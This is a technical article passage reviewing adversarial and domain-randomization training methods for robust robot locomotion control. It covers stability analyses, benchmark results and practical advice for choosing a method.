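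The severity of the test matters as much as the baseline. A robust method has little to improve when the changes are as mild as those Eysenbach and colleagues found too easy for standard algorithms. Adversarial methods have an advantage under strong attacks of the kind they trained against. It makes sense to report results under both mild changes and strong attacks, along with a baseline trained for the same number of steps with random forces of the same maximum size.

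### Why alternating updates can become unstable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the alternating scheme on systems simple enough to analyse exactly. In one example, a single number $x$ measures the deviation from balance:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

The controller chooses $u=-Kx$ and the adversary chooses $w=-Lx$. The controller minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the sum of

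$$x^2 + u^2 - 2.07\,w^2$$

With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, each step leaves 63% of the deviation, so the system is stable. Under a constant disturbance $w$, the deviation settles at a size of about $0.41\,w$. The controller's penalty is then $3.6\,w^2$ per step, while the adversary's is only $2.07\,w^2$. A larger $w$ is therefore always better for the adversary, so it has no best strategy. As the adversary's updates increase $L$, the system becomes unstable at about $L=2.5$.

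At the solution of the game, $K$ is about −5.5. The controller's cost from the same constant disturbance is then only $1.2\,w^2$, so the adversary loses by making it. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives a similar condition for a wider class of linear systems. If that condition is not met, the adversary's disturbances can grow without limit.

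A good starting point isn't always enough. In another run, Zhang, Hu and Başar started from $K=-6.6$, which passes this check, and let the adversary converge to its best response, $L=-2.56$. When they then kept improving the controller against that frozen adversary, the system again became unstable. The adversary's payment counts as a gain for the controller, so the controller's cost per step is now

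$$(1 + K^2 - 2.07\times 2.56^2)\,x^2 \approx (K^2 - 12.6)\,x^2$$

This is negative when $K$ lies between −3.5 and 3.5. Longer-lasting deviations then lower the total cost, so minimizing the cost moves $K$ to the edge of stability and beyond.

RARL limits the adversary's force and doesn't penalize its use, so it doesn't have this loophole. But in both cases, adapting fully to one fixed adversary can produce a policy that does badly against anything else. To avoid this, Zhang, Hu and Başar change the controller one small step at a time and let the adversary converge after each step. They prove that this method reaches the solution of the game if the initial controller already limits the effect of disturbances sufficiently. They also describe how to prepare such a controller. After this preparation, the example that started at $K=-4.6$ converged even when the controller and adversary took turns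 making one update each.

Nobody can check the same condition exactly for a walking robot. A practical substitute is to start with a policy that already survives weak pushes and gradually raise the force limit.

Experiments with neural networks suggest the same. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, found that performance fell when they gave the adversary more updates than the policy, although in theory the order should not have mattered for one of their methods. The drop may be partly because the policy also received fewer updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* adds that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy, and that an overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust.

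### Overcautious gaits

Even perfectly stable training can produce a useless gait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary can always topple a hopping Hopper after 200 steps but can never topple one that stands still. Under attack, hopping earns about 760 and standing earns about 1,000 from the survival bonus, so standing scores higher on the minimax objective. If the harmful sequence of pushes occurred in only 1% of real episodes, hopping would average about 3,770.

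Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the largest disturbance limit that doesn't noticeably lower the return on the normal body, which a developer can observe during training. The rule protects normal performance but may not make the policy more robust. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it produces policies much like those of ordinary SAC.

### Disturbing the commands

Tessler and colleagues limit the adversary to the robot's own motors. In their NR-MDP method, the robot carries out a blend of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

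$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, blending changes a command of 0.6 to 0.44 if the adversary chooses −1. In Tessler and colleagues' PR-MDP method, the adversary's action instead replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. They compare blending to a steady force or a change in mass, and replacement to a sudden push.

The developer chooses only one number, $\alpha$, and doesn't need a list of physical parameters. But the adversary can produce only forces that the motors can produce. Hopper has three motors and six degrees of freedom, so no disturbed command can reproduce a direct push on the torso in mid-air.

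Both methods were tuned on Hopper, and the policies were tested with masses not used in training. PR-MDP worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, whereas NR-MDP showed no clear pattern. With these settings, both methods beat DDPG on most other bodies, with and without disturbances. PR-MDP did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.

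On Hopper, PR-MDP trained without exploration noise still beat DDPG trained with it. The adversary's interference apparently made the policy try enough different actions. This may also explain why RARL had fewer poor training runs.

### Choosing the robot's parameters

M2TD3, from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), searches for harmful masses and friction values instead of forces. Its critic estimates future reward from the state, the action and the physical parameters $\omega$:

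$$Q(s,a,\omega)$$

The program can therefore search a fixed range for the $\omega$ with the lowest estimate and improve the policy there. This doesn't depend on whether resistance to forces carries over to changes in mass, but the developer has to know which parameters will change and by how much.

M2TD3 had the best worst-case return on most bodies in Zouitine and colleagues' comparison. But domain randomization, which optimizes average return, sometimes has a better worst case, especially when performance varies little over the range. The M2TD3 paper suggests this happens because the minimax problem is harder to optimize than an average.

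### Training against a group of adversaries

A single adversary can get stuck on one kind of attack, or train the policy against an attack that would never occur in practice. ROLAH trains $m$ adversaries and updates the policy to raise its average return against the $k$ adversaries where that return is lowest. Suppose the returns against five adversaries are 600, 900, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,000. With $k=2$, the update is based on the average of the lowest two, which is 750. With $k=1$, it would use only the 600, and with $k=5$ it would use the average of all five, much as RAP does.

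In Dong and colleagues' table, ROLAH has the highest return under attack on all three bodies. On Walker2d it scored 0.68 under attack, twice RARL's 0.34, and did no worse in the undisturbed test. Its undisturbed score has a spread of 0.44, though, so some runs probably failed.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a modest number of adversaries, growing only as $1/\varepsilon$, is enough to approximate the worst one with an error of $\varepsilon$. But the theorem they cite gives only a lower bound on this number, so many more could be needed.

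### Making the adversary pay for large disturbances

Lee and Lee's CoDRA returns to the H-infinity idea that disturbances should have a price. The controller minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of poor control at each step and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. Increasing every force by 10% raises the denominator by 21%, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost rises by more than 21%. Taken literally, the ratio would also reward an adversary that does almost nothing, because a random start causes some cost even without a disturbance. The program adds 1 to the quantities it divides by, which weakens this incentive.

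Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two systems, a single and a double pendulum on a cart, so their results say nothing direct about walking. They removed the adversary for the tests and applied a constant sideways force to the pole. These are the average costs on the double pendulum, compared with the best other method at each force:

| Force | CoDRA | Best other method | CoDRA's falls |
|---|---|---|---|
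| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) | 78% |

The training limit was 5, so only the last row tests extrapolation, and CoDRA's lead nearly disappears there. In the first row, ordinary DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's even without a force, which suggests that 100,000 training steps were too few for this baseline to learn the task properly.

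For the mass grid, Lee and Lee halved, kept or doubled the mass of each link. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for PR-MDP. CoDRA's average lead across the grid over training with random forces could be due to chance.

On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no clear advantage. Its cost was 1.91 without disturbances, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and 34.1 under the largest force, compared with 28.5 for RARL. Its highest cost across the mass combinations was 16.7, compared with 11.8 for domain randomization. The costs varied so much between training runs that few of these differences are reliable.

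### Evidence from a real humanoid

Zhang, Cao and colleagues' trials with a real Unitree G1 are more relevant to walking. Their adversary is also penalized for attacking, but the penalty depends on the number of steps on which it interferes, which favors waiting until the robot is vulnerable. The policy trained against it succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the policy trained with random disturbances.

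That gap is about 4.6 standard errors, far too large to explain by chance variation between trials. But the comparison covers only two trained policies, and both Tessler and colleagues and Lee and Lee report difficulties that suggest another adversarial training run could turn out differently.

### Choosing between an adversary and many simulated models

The failure that the stress test found is the best guide to the method.

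| Failure found | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Falls at a low friction, long delay or heavy payload that the robot will meet | Domain randomization over the measured range |
| Falls only at bad combinations of known parameters | EPOpt or M2TD3 |
| Falls under certain sequences of pushes or sensor errors | An adversary that controls the same inputs |
| Several unrelated failures | Domain randomization, then an adversary in a small share of episodes |

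Domain randomization also gives the adversary a sturdier policy to start from, which Zhang, Hu and Başar's analysis suggests is important.

Computing time matters less than it used to. Naik and colleagues trained a Go2 policy in about 11 minutes, so ten training runs of twice that length would take less than four hours. Using a group of adversaries takes more computing, because ROLAH runs trial episodes with every adversary twice before each policy update, which means 20 batches per update with ten adversaries. The developer's time is usually the bigger constraint, since the force limit and the balance of updates may need new settings for each robot. A team that can do only one or two training runs is better off with domain randomization.

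The developer should also decide before training how much normal speed the robot can lose. If the limit is 5%, they could train with maximum forces of 25, 50 and 100 newtons and keep the largest force that stays within that limit. If the robot can't lose any speed, it is safer to use the adversary in only a few percent of episodes, as in the repair of the ANYmal policy.

Each candidate and a policy trained for just as long with random forces of the same size then have to be tested against new adversaries and in the mass and friction sweeps. If the random-force policy does equally well, it is the better choice because it is much easier to retrain when the robot changes.
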